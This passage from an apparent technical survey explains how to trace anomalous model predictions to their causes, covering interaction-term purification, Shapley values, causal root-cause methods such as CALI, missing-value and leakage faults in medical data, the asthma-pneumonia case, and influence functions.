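Pair terms introduce another ambiguity. Consider a model that adds 2 to the log-odds of applicants who have both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, and adds nothing for anyone else. The most obvious way to write this is as a pair term of +2. But the model could also add 2 for high debt, add 2 for a missed payment, and use the pair term to subtract 2 from anyone with at least one of the two problems. Every applicant gets the same score either way. For someone with both problems, the contributions are:

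| Version | Intercept | Debt | Missed payment | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term only | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Separate terms with a correction | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Purified | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 |

The version with separate terms is especially misleading for someone with high debt and no missed payment. Debt contributes +2 and the pair term contributes −2, so debt ranks at the top even though the total effect is zero.

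Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose choosing the version in which each pair term contains only what the single-feature terms cannot express. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of the pair table into the single-feature terms until every row and column averages zero.

In the example, the pair table starts with 2 in the cell for high debt and a missed payment, and 0 in the other three. If the four combinations are equally common, the calculation goes as follows:

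1. The high-debt row averages 1. Subtracting this leaves −1 and +1 in the row, and the debt term for high debt gains 1.
2. The column for no missed payment now averages −0.5, and the other column averages +0.5. These amounts move to the missed-payment term.
3. The pair table now contains +0.5 when an applicant has both problems or neither, and −0.5 when the applicant has only one.
4. The debt term averages 0.5, which moves to the intercept.

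No prediction changes at any step. When the combinations are not equally common, the algorithm uses weighted averages and may need several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues found that the first pass made nearly all of the adjustment. InterpretML includes the algorithm as its *purify* function.

Purification makes a noticeable difference in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on California house prices, and its original table for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error. Explainable boosting machines need less correction because they fit the single-feature terms first. But in a model of deaths in intensive care, purification still substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

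The purified terms are unique only for a given distribution of the data. If 10% of applicants have high debt and 10% independently have a missed payment, the purified pair term for someone with both is +1.62 instead of +0.5, and debt and the missed payment contribute +0.18 each, even though the applicant and the model haven't changed. In additive models of COMPAS scores, the choice of distribution changed the size of the single-feature effects and occasionally their sign. Lengerich and colleagues say the true distribution of cases is the right one to use, but it is seldom known. An investigator comparing two releases should at least purify both with the same data, so that a shift in the applicant population doesn't look like a change in the model.

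In *pureGAM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) build the same kind of condition into training, so the terms are unique without later correction.

### Why a split by feature can fail

Purification determines the size of a pair term, but the term still belongs to two features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some functions, every set of per-feature contributions is inaccurate, even though a single number per feature would make ranking easier.

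The insertion error measures how inaccurate the contributions are. Starting with all the features set to zero, switching on a subset of them changes the function's output. For each possible subset, this change is compared with the sum of the contributions of the features in it. The insertion error is the total of these differences.

Suppose that in the debt example, high debt contributes a and a missed payment contributes b. Either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so the errors in those two cases are |a| and |b|. Together they add 2 to the prediction, so the error is |2 − a − b|. The three errors add up to at least 2 for any a and b. If the pair has one joint contribution of 2 instead, all three errors are zero.

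You and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for functions that add two products with some features in common. In their calculations, the bound grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that m groups of features are enough to reduce the error to zero for a polynomial with m terms. The lower bound is a result about interactions, because the features in the theorem multiply each other, although they describe the difficulty as one of correlated features. Two correlated incomes in a linear model can have exact contributions by this measure, even though the training data may not determine those contributions.

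A group's contribution narrows the search to a combination of features, and the investigator still has to check each feature in it.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, an additive model that gives each feature a single contribution even when features interact. A feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. A model with pair terms spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-dimensional tables.

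CALM was more accurate than an explainable boosting machine without pair terms on 11 of 24 datasets and about equal on the other 13. Compared with one that had pair terms, it was better on one dataset, about equal on 12 and worse on 11. In a user study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves and 34% using pair tables. The study did not balance the order of the two formats or the datasets, so practice may explain some of the difference.

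Correcting one feature in CALM can switch the curves of others, which complicates root-cause analysis. In the rentals model, temperature and year have different curves before and after 6:30 am. Correcting the hour from 6 to 7 raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. Because a wrong value's contribution can differ from the effect of correcting it, an investigator needs to rerun the model to find that effect.

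CALM also has to assign each interaction to a feature. In the debt example, it could have two curves for missed payments, one for each level of debt, or two curves for debt. If the four combinations were equally common, the intercept would be 0.5, and the remaining +1.5 could appear entirely under missed payments or entirely under debt. Training keeps whichever arrangement best reproduces a more complex model, and small changes in the data can change which one that is. When CALM's developers refitted it on five overlapping parts of each dataset, all five versions had the same conditions for 71% of the features.

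### Shapley values for opaque models

An opaque model has no list of contributions to read, so people often calculate Shapley values instead, usually with SHAP. The idea comes from game theory. Imagine learning a case's features one at a time. Before learning any of them, the expected prediction is the average over all cases, and each new feature changes it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all the possible orders:

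φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i.

In the second fever-and-cough tree, learning about the cough first raises the expected score by 25, from 25 to 50. Learning about it after the fever raises the score by 45, from 45 to 90. These two increases average 35, so cough gets 35 and fever gets the remaining 30 of the 65-point total. In the first tree, each gets 30. Cough's value now rises when the model depends on it more, a property Lundberg and colleagues call consistency. They asked 34 people to divide the credit in the first tree, and an equal split was the most common answer.

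Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that for an additive model without interactions, the usual version of SHAP recovers the shape functions exactly, even if the features are correlated. In the credit example, SHAP would give income the same +3.4 if its reference data were the data used to centre the curves. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature and its mean.

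When features interact, Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the features involved. In the debt example, with the four combinations equally common, high debt and the missed payment each get 0.75, made up of 0.5 from the purified single-feature term and half of the 0.5 in the pair term. Suppose the missed payment is a recording error and the debt record is accurate. Both have the same Shapley value, but correcting the error would lower the score by 2, far more than 0.75. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that nobody can tell from the values alone whether a model uses separate effects or complicated interactions. A feature can even get a value of zero because its interactions cancel out.

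Shapley values also depend on how v(S) treats the unknown features. The marginal version, which Filom and colleagues describe as "true to the model", fills them in with values from the data, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version, which they describe as "true to the data", uses only values that occur together with the known ones. In the conditional version, a feature the model never uses can get credit because it correlates with one the model does use, which could send an investigator to the wrong input. The marginal version avoids this, but it may run the model on unrealistic combinations, such as one applicant's income with another's debts. Causal versions, which need a model of how the inputs affect one another, are more useful for finding where a change in the inputs began.

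One version of TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' fast algorithm for trees, estimates v(S) from the share of training cases in each branch. Filom and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function, and for a sizeable share of cases this version ranked a different feature first in each tree. The two trees' marginal Shapley values were identical. US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so two lenders using this version could give the same applicant different reasons even if their models made identical decisions.

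## Telling a bad measurement from a real change in the inputs

Splitting a score can lead an investigator to a suspicious value, such as the income of 48 in the credit example. If the value is a recording error, the investigator should correct it and run the model again. If the applicant really earned almost nothing, the investigator should keep the value, because changing it would hide information the lender needs.

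An odd reading from a machine can also be either a sensor error or a sign of a real fault. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025) presents data from 93 substations that supply buildings with heat from a shared network, including 73 faults that service staff confirmed and corrected. The faults ranged from wrong control settings to broken components. Models of normal operation detected 60% of them before a customer reported a problem, on average 3.9 days earlier. Treating the odd readings as sensor errors and replacing them with typical values would have removed that warning.

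### How a misread value differs from a real one

A single odd number rarely shows whether it is a bad measurement or a real change, but the variables it affects often do. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) uses an example with four variables, in which X affects W and Y, and Y affects Z. To put numbers on it, suppose X is the number of days someone worked in a month, W the number of lunches they bought at work, Y their pay and Z the tax on it. The job pays 100 a day, and the tax is 20%.

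| | Days worked (X) | Lunches (W) | Recorded pay (Y) | Tax (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Misread pay | 20 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Real drop in pay | 20 | 20 | 200 | 40 |

In the second row, the pay is too low for the days worked, and the tax is too high for the pay. A single misread pay value would explain both mismatches. If the pay really was 200, someone must also have separately taken ten times too much tax. In the third row, the pay still doesn't fit the days worked, but the tax fits the pay, so the worker probably did receive 200. The lunches fit the days worked in every row, which suggests that the number of days is right.

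Suhr and colleagues turn this reasoning into a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable appears twice, once as its true value and once as its measured value. Each true value depends on the true values of its causes and on random noise. A measured value normally equals the true one and affects nothing else in the graph.

A mechanism fault replaces a variable's true value, so the variables downstream respond to the new value. They do not respond to a measurement fault, which replaces only the measured value.

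Their algorithm, CALI, looks for the most plausible set of faults in each record:

1. It fits an additive model that predicts each variable from its direct causes. It fits the median instead of the mean, so that anomalies already in the data have less influence.
2. It uses the prediction errors to estimate how likely any given departure from the prediction is.
3. It starts by assuming that every record is free of faults, and then tries adding faults where the values fit badly.
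4. To test for a measurement fault, it ignores the recorded value, draws 100 plausible true values based on the causes, and checks how well the effects fit them. To test for a mechanism fault, it keeps the recorded value and no longer requires it to fit its causes, but the effects must still fit it.
5. It accepts a fault only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for adding one. The penalty is larger for faults that are rarer in the dataset.

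In the second row of the table, the plausible values for pay are close to 2,000, and a tax of 400 fits them well. If the pay of 200 were real, a second fault would be needed to explain the tax. In the researchers' simulated data, each possible fault had a probability of about 0.35%, so before anyone looked at the values, a given pair of faults was nearly 300 times less likely than either one alone.

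A more basic reason to prefer few faults is that every variable could count as a root cause if any number of mechanisms could have changed, as *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) points out. The preference could still mislead if one event damages several values, as when a clerk shifts a row of a spreadsheet by one column. However, Suhr and colleagues tested pairs of faults that occurred together and found little loss of performance.

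### How well the method works

The simulated datasets had 2,000 records and 15 variables, with faults in about 10% of the records. With 15 variables there are over a billion possible combinations of faults, so CALI adds faults one at a time. On a problem with only three variables, where the researchers could check every combination, CALI did almost as well as the exhaustive search and took 48 seconds instead of 1,191.

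They also used two real datasets with known or widely accepted causal graphs. Causal Chambers comes from a laboratory light tunnel, and the Sachs dataset contains measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. They created mechanism faults by mixing in records from experiments that had changed a variable. They created measurement faults by copying a single value from such a record into a normal one.

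One comparison method was adapted from earlier causal work such as *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022). Another, AE-SHAP, applied Shapley values to a neural network trained to reconstruct normal records, without a causal graph. The main score was the share of a method's top candidates that were true root causes, counting as many candidates as the record had root causes.

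Given the true graph for Causal Chambers, CALI located 87% of root causes when the faults were of medium strength and 90% when they were strong. Only AE-SHAP matched it, and only on strong faults. When CALI had to learn the graph from the data, it recovered fewer than a fifth of the true links, and AE-SHAP did better. The light tunnel's graph is also very shallow, which makes the root cause easier to find without causal information.

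All the methods did badly on the Sachs data, where the faults were weak. AE-SHAP located 28% of root causes, and CALI located 19% with the accepted graph and 24% with a learned one. The accepted graph leaves out feedback loops that exist in the cells, which may explain why it didn't help.

CALI was much better at telling the two kinds of fault apart once it had found them. On the Sachs data with the accepted graph, it classified 86% correctly, compared with 66% for a simple rule that classified a fault as a measurement error if none of the variable's direct effects looked unusual. Guessing would get 50%. These figures cover only the faults that CALI had located, so we can learn little from them about the many it missed. With learned graphs, neither approach was consistently better on real data.

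Errors in the graph can also make root causes harder to locate. On medium-strength faults in Causal Chambers, removing 20 links lowered the share of root causes located by 15 percentage points, and reversing 20 lowered it by 14. Adding 20 false links made almost no difference. So an investigator who is unsure whether one variable affects another should probably include the link.

Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips and examined some of its most confident findings. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, lasted 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The distance was clearly wrong, since the taxi would have had to travel at over three times the speed of sound. CALI classified another trip, which cost $52 for 1.8 miles, as a mechanism fault. "Fault" is misleading here, because the fare was the correct flat rate for JFK airport. If a model predicted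 a much lower fare for this trip, the remedy would be to add the rate type as a feature.

### When nothing downstream can settle it

CALI cannot tell a bad measurement from a real change at a variable with no downstream effects. Suppose the tax in the payroll example is 40 when the pay is 2,000. Either someone recorded the tax wrongly or the employer really deducted too little, and the data would be the same in both cases. Suhr and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind would not help. The investigator needs another source, such as the tax office's receipt, or the application form used to check income in the credit example.

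A useful check on a recorded value has to come from something that responded to the true value, such as a bank deposit when the value is someone's pay. The model's prediction can't serve as a check, because the model calculates it from the recorded value whether or not that value is right. Features that the system calculates from other features have the same problem. If payroll software had calculated the tax from a mistyped pay of 200, the tax would be 40, and the typing error would look like a real drop in pay.

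### Tracing a real change to where it began

If the value is real, the next step is to find its root cause, which isn't always the most extreme variable. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues give an example in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019). Let Y = X + N, where X and the noise N are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3, which is about 2.1 of its own standard deviations from the mean. Y is slightly more extreme than X, but noise of at least 1 occurs 16% of the time, so Y is roughly what we would expect given X, and X is the better place to look for the cause.

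Budhathoki and colleagues developed this idea into a method for measuring how much each cause contributed to an outlier. They define the outlier score of a value as −log P, where P is the probability of a value at least as extreme, so a one-in-a-thousand event scores 6.9. Each variable is a known function of its direct causes and its own noise, so the method can calculate the noise from the data. It then replaces the noise at one variable after another with ordinary random values and measures how much less likely the outlier becomes. Each variable's contribution depends on the order of replacement, so the method averages over all orders, as Shapley values do. The contributions add up to the outlier score.

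In their hypothetical example, a shopping website responds very slowly to one customer, and its shipping, buying and database services are slow too. The method attributes 58% of the outlier to the web service itself, 40% to the database, and 1% each to shipping and buying, whose delays mostly come from elsewhere. In a real case, they examined four days of extreme flow at a station just below where three English rivers meet. High flows upstream explained almost all of the peak on 16 March 2019, so there was no reason to suspect the gauge at the station.

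In simulations with linear relationships, the method ranked root causes better than ranking variables by how extreme their values were. Its advantage shrank as the researchers removed links from the graph, but it was no worse than the simpler ranking even with 40% of the links missing.

Unlike CALI, this approach does not distinguish a misread value from a real change. Unusual noise means only that a variable's value didn't fit its causes. In the second row of the payroll table, the noise would be extreme for both pay and tax, even though there was only one typing error.

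The method also needs the equations linking the variables, and has to apply them to extreme values, where there is little data. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, consider this a basic statistical weakness. They show that when there is one root cause and the graph has a simple branching structure, choosing the variable with the highest outlier score is a reasonable shortcut. Janzing and colleagues had already proved part of the reason, which is that if a cause scores at least c, its effect has at most an e⁻³ (about 5%) chance of scoring at least c + 3. In their example with X and Y, the shortcut picks the wrong variable, but the two scores differ by only about 0.3.

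Small faults are hard to trace with any of these methods. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) applied the Shapley approach to a model's prediction errors and found that it could have difficulty when a fault was smaller than the ordinary noise.

### Why putting causes first can mislead

Asymmetric Shapley values also favour root causes. Ordinary Shapley values split the credit for shared information between a cause and its effect. The asymmetric version averages only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. If a badly configured mobile-phone mast causes congestion, and both predict poor service, the configuration gets the credit for the information they share.

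This works when the features contain overlapping information, but it can fail when they interact. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a target equal to X₁ × X₂, where the features are independent and both average zero. Suppose X₁ is a very unusual 3 and X₂ is an ordinary 1. If X₁ comes first, learning it leaves the expected target at 0, because X₂ still averages zero. Learning X₂ then raises the expected target to 3, so X₂ gets all the credit, even though X₁ is the unusual value.

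They found a similar effect in data on violent crime in US communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.6% of the variation in crime on its own, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.2%. Together they explained 22.7%. If age comes first, the marriage feature gets the remaining 15.1%, far more than it explains alone, so the order favours the second feature even though it was meant to favour the first.

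Kelen and colleagues recommend additive models, which cannot represent such interactions. In an additive model, the two crime features together explained 10.8%, and the marriage feature's share fell to 3.2% when it came second. The one remaining exception is a pair of features that predict well only together. If X₁ = 0.1A + B and X₂ = 0.1A − B, where A and B are independent and equally variable, each feature alone is almost useless for predicting A, but 5X₁ + 5X₂ equals A exactly, so whichever feature comes second gets nearly all the credit. Kelen and colleagues found no such case in their datasets.

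The restriction can reduce accuracy considerably. An additive model of air pollution in five Chinese cities left 83% of the variation unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted model. On the crime data, the gap was smaller, with 41% unexplained compared with 38%.

### Faults in feature preparation

Many bad values come from errors in the code that prepares features, and these errors often affect thousands of records in the same way. If the training data contains them too, the model will have learned from them, so a wrong value may look normal beside the others.

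Wrong units usually put values off by a recognisable factor, like the 1,000 in the credit example. A factor of about 2.2 suggests a mix-up between pounds and kilograms. Checking whether all the affected records came from the same form or supplier also helps.

A reversed encoding swaps the meaning of a feature's values, such as using 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* suggests looking at the plotted effect of each feature. If a feature known to lower the outcome appears to raise it, its encoding may be reversed. When the training and live data share the reversed encoding, the predictions are still right and only the labels are misleading. The predictions go wrong if only one dataset is reversed, which can happen when the feature code changes between releases.

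Missing values are more difficult because they often go unnoticed. The same article describes a model of river flow in the western United States whose errors rose sharply for the latest forecast date, when it should have had the most information. For that date, shuffling the weather features did not change the model's accuracy. The author had accidentally replaced those features with missing values, which the software accepts without an error message.

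### Missing values in medical records

In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) used explainable boosting machines to find faults of this kind in hospital data. In a dataset for predicting deaths from pneumonia, 91% of patients had a zero in place of a missing heart rate. Most of them probably had a normal heart rate that nobody wrote down. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125.

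The model learned that a heart rate of zero was the safest, with a contribution of −0.04. It had no data between 38 and 125, so it filled the gap from the dangerous rates on either side, giving a contribution of +0.22. A new patient with an accurately recorded heart rate of 75 would therefore get a higher risk than one with no recorded heart rate. The bad measurements behind this anomalous prediction are in the old patients' records, not the new patient's. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

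Replacing missing values with the average causes a different error. In one intensive care dataset, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip the test when a patient's circulation looks good. Someone had filled the gaps with the average of the other patients, 323.6, well below the healthy level of about 1,000. The model's risk curve drops sharply at 323 because most patients with that value are healthy people whose ratio nobody measured. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 has impaired lungs, but the model assigns them the same low risk.

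Chen and colleagues point out that editing the curve can fix the heart-rate problem, because the unmeasured patients are all at zero and the faulty range is empty. Editing cannot fix the P/F ratio problem, because healthy and sick patients have the same recorded value. They recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, and retraining.

They also built a detector for harmful averages. It calculates how sharply each feature's curve bends at every point, picks out the most unusual 5% of points, and checks whether the feature's average is among them. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data, including one whose spike was too small for the researchers to notice.

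More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values were not safer. Two popular methods estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements or from similar patients. Both learn from patients whose P/F ratio doctors measured, and those patients were sicker, so both methods gave unmeasured patients ratios far below the healthy level. This lowered the predicted risk for sick patients across ratios from 0 to 800, instead of at a single point.

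To find out why values were missing, Chen and colleagues trained models to predict when they would be missing. Urea values were missing more often when a patient's temperature was normal, probably because doctors saw less need for a blood test. Sodium was almost never missing when bilirubin was present, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium.

### Features that leak the answer

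A feature leaks the answer if it contains information about the outcome that won't be available when the model makes a real prediction. Suppose a model of loan defaults includes the number of calls from the debt-collection department. In historical data, this feature identifies defaulters almost perfectly. For a new applicant it is always zero, so the model predicts a low risk for nearly everyone. The zero is accurate, so correcting the input can't fix the problem.

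*Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* recommends looking for features that are suspiciously important. Such a feature may simply be a good predictor, so the investigator should check whether the system recorded its value before or after the outcome.

Missing medical tests are a borderline case. A missing P/F ratio reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is breathing well, and the model can legitimately use that judgement if it is available at prediction time. But if the hospital starts testing everyone, the model loses this information, and its predictions may get worse even though every new measurement is accurate.

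## Checking what the model learned, and from which training data

If the inputs are accurate and the prediction is still strange, the model may have learned something false, or something true that is unsuitable for the decision. In an additive model, the investigator can plot the curve for the feature that contributed most to the prediction and check whether its shape makes sense. If it doesn't, the next step is to find the training examples that produced it.

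### Reading a shape function

Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build an additive model of the risk of death (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The contribution of age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50. It then rises slowly until 66 and quickly after that, reaching +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old therefore has about 1.9 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical 45-year-old. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, and it falls after 100.

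To judge which of these details to trust, Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars one standard deviation above and below the curve. The bars are fairly narrow between ages 65 and 70, so the jump at 67 may be real. They are wider from 86 upwards, and very few patients are 95 or over, so the fall after 100 is probably noise. If the model gave a 103-year-old woman a surprisingly low risk, this part of the curve would be the first thing to check.

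A flat stretch in a curve can mean that the feature makes no difference in that range, or that the model had no data there. The heart-rate curve in the same model barely changes between 40 and 120 because of the missing heart rates described earlier. A histogram of the training data under each curve shows such gaps.

A valley in a risk curve is often normal, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. A peak is more suspicious, because beyond it a worse measurement lowers the predicted risk. In the pneumonia data, the curve for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a valley at the healthy level of about 1 mg/dL and a peak at about 3.5 mg/dL.

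In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) automated the search for jumps and peaks. To test a jump, they replaced it with a straight line between the neighbouring points and compared how well the two versions of the curve predicted patients' outcomes. To find peaks, they looked for places where the curve stopped rising and started falling. They repeated this on resampled data, which helped separate real features from noise.

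However, a narrow error bar shows only that the pattern is in the data. It doesn't show that the pattern is safe to use.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.

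Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

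Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 8% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma. For patients with asthma, the records contain only the 8% rate, so a model that predicts 8% is accurate. It will also do well on test data, because the test patients received the same care. But if a hospital uses the prediction to send patients with asthma home, it takes away the treatment that lowered their risk, and 20% of them will die.

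The project rejected the neural networks, even though they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

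The additive model of 2015 found the asthma pattern again, and was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised as problems. Lengerich and colleagues later estimated these effects in pneumonia data from 78 US hospitals. Asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death (a contribution of about −0.22 to the log-odds), chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The results did not depend on the type of model, so training a different type on the same data would not have solved the problem.

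In this case, the records were accurate and the model fitted them correctly. The root cause was that the model predicted the risk of death under usual care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without it. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would be right for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under usual care. An investigator therefore needs to know what decision a curve will inform before judging it.

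### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment rules can also produce sudden changes in risk. Suppose the risk of death rises smoothly with a blood measurement, and doctors start an effective treatment at 150. The observed risk then drops at 150 because patients above that level are treated. If doctors follow the rule only loosely, the risk peaks around the threshold and then declines gradually.

Lengerich and colleagues looked for such patterns in three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, collected over three decades. In all three, the risk of death rose when blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although they were sicker. According to treatment records, patients received more water and electrolytes at these levels. In the newest data, the risk from creatinine was highest between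 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous kidney replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.

The age curve in the oldest records jumped at 50, 55 and 60. These jumps became smoother in later records, but one at 80 remained in all three datasets. Biology seems unlikely to produce a jump at 60 in one decade and not in the next, so a jump that fades is probably due to medical practice. Persistent jumps are harder to interpret because treatment rules can also last for decades, as the sodium pattern suggests.

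Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects. The jump at 67 in the pneumonia model may have such a cause, since many patients would have retired at about 65, which could have changed their insurance, activity and willingness to see a doctor. But noise, correlated features and unrecorded variables can also cause jumps. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish that treatment thresholds cause the patterns they found. For a single anomaly, an investigator can at least check whether treatment changes at the same value as the curve.

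### Asking a language model to look for faults

A doctor can look at all 56 terms in the pneumonia model, but Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000. A reviewer can save time by giving the curves to a language model as tables of numbers and asking which ones look wrong and how to repair them. The language model may have learned enough medicine to flag a curve in which asthma lowers risk.

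*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested whether a language model could find deliberately planted flaws in clinical prediction models using only the ability to send inputs and examine the results, without reading any curves. It found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with the same result in all three blinded runs of each model, and almost always listed that flaw first. A script written for the purpose also found nearly every flaw, so the language model may be most useful when nobody has time to write one.

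The language model also described the clinical models more accurately than did an additive model that an analyst had fitted to imitate them. Most of the mistakes in its descriptions concerned small effects, with a median size of 0.15 in log-odds.

The language model did much worse at discovering new medical relationships. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it proposed held up in later patients, which was twice the rate for random pairs of variables but lower than the rate for a shorter list from a conventional statistical scan. A language model therefore seems useful for deciding which curves to check first, but letting it redraw them without evidence from new patients would be risky. It could also "repair" a surprising curve that was correct, such as the asthma curve in an insurer's model.

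### Influence functions

The most direct way to learn whether a training example caused a suspicious pattern is to remove the example, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing every example this way would take a training run for each, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

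The method uses the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. For a training example z and the anomalous case z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates the direction and relative distance the parameters would move without z. Multiplying this by ∇L(z′) and dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in loss on the anomalous case z′ from removing z. A positive value means z helped the prediction, and a negative value means z hurt it.

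Suppose a courier company predicts every delivery time as the average of 100 past delivery times. Ninety-nine deliveries took 30 minutes, and a clerk mistakenly recorded the other as 130, so the prediction is 31. The next delivery takes 20 minutes. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the prediction minus the recorded time, and H is 1.

| Training example | Influence | Estimated change in loss if removed | Actual change |
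|---|---|---|---|
| A normal delivery (30) | 11 × 1 = 11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| The typing error (130) | 11 × (−99) = −1,089 | −10.9 | −10.5 |

The estimate for the typing error is slightly off because the formula treats the effect of removal as linear. With a neural network, the errors can be much larger. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. The Hessian may also have no inverse, and the usual remedy, adding a small constant along its diagonal, changes what the formula estimates. Even real retraining gives noisy results, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

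The Hessian is also far too big to calculate. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations:

- GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are.
- TrackStar replaces it with a matrix based on how compressed gradients vary together across examples.
- K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time, using products of much smaller matrices.

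*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends influence functions to concept bottleneck models, in which a training example can have wrong concept labels as well as a wrong answer.

### Text that resembles an output and text that caused it

Suppose a language model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and a search of its training data finds a forum post with exactly that sentence. The error may come from Sydney appearing near "Australia" far more often than Canberra does, rather than from the post, in which case deleting the post would not correct the error.

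To test whether influence functions find causes, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four points of grammar, they also trained a model on the same data without the sentences that illustrated it. One of these points is that words such as "anymore" usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model trained on all the data preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs for this rule. Its counterpart trained without the relevant sentences did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the first model had largely learned the rule from those sentences.

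They then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each test came from the removed set. To focus on the rule, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect version of the test from its influence on the correct one. With the best approximation, the share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". K-FAC did best on grammar, and GradSim did worst overall. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right kind of sentence every time for reflexives, where the clue is a particular word, but did no better than influence functions on the other points of grammar.

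Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", even though it contains no reflexive. Sindlinger and colleagues cite some evidence that such sentences matter. Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that did not directly show a rule, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

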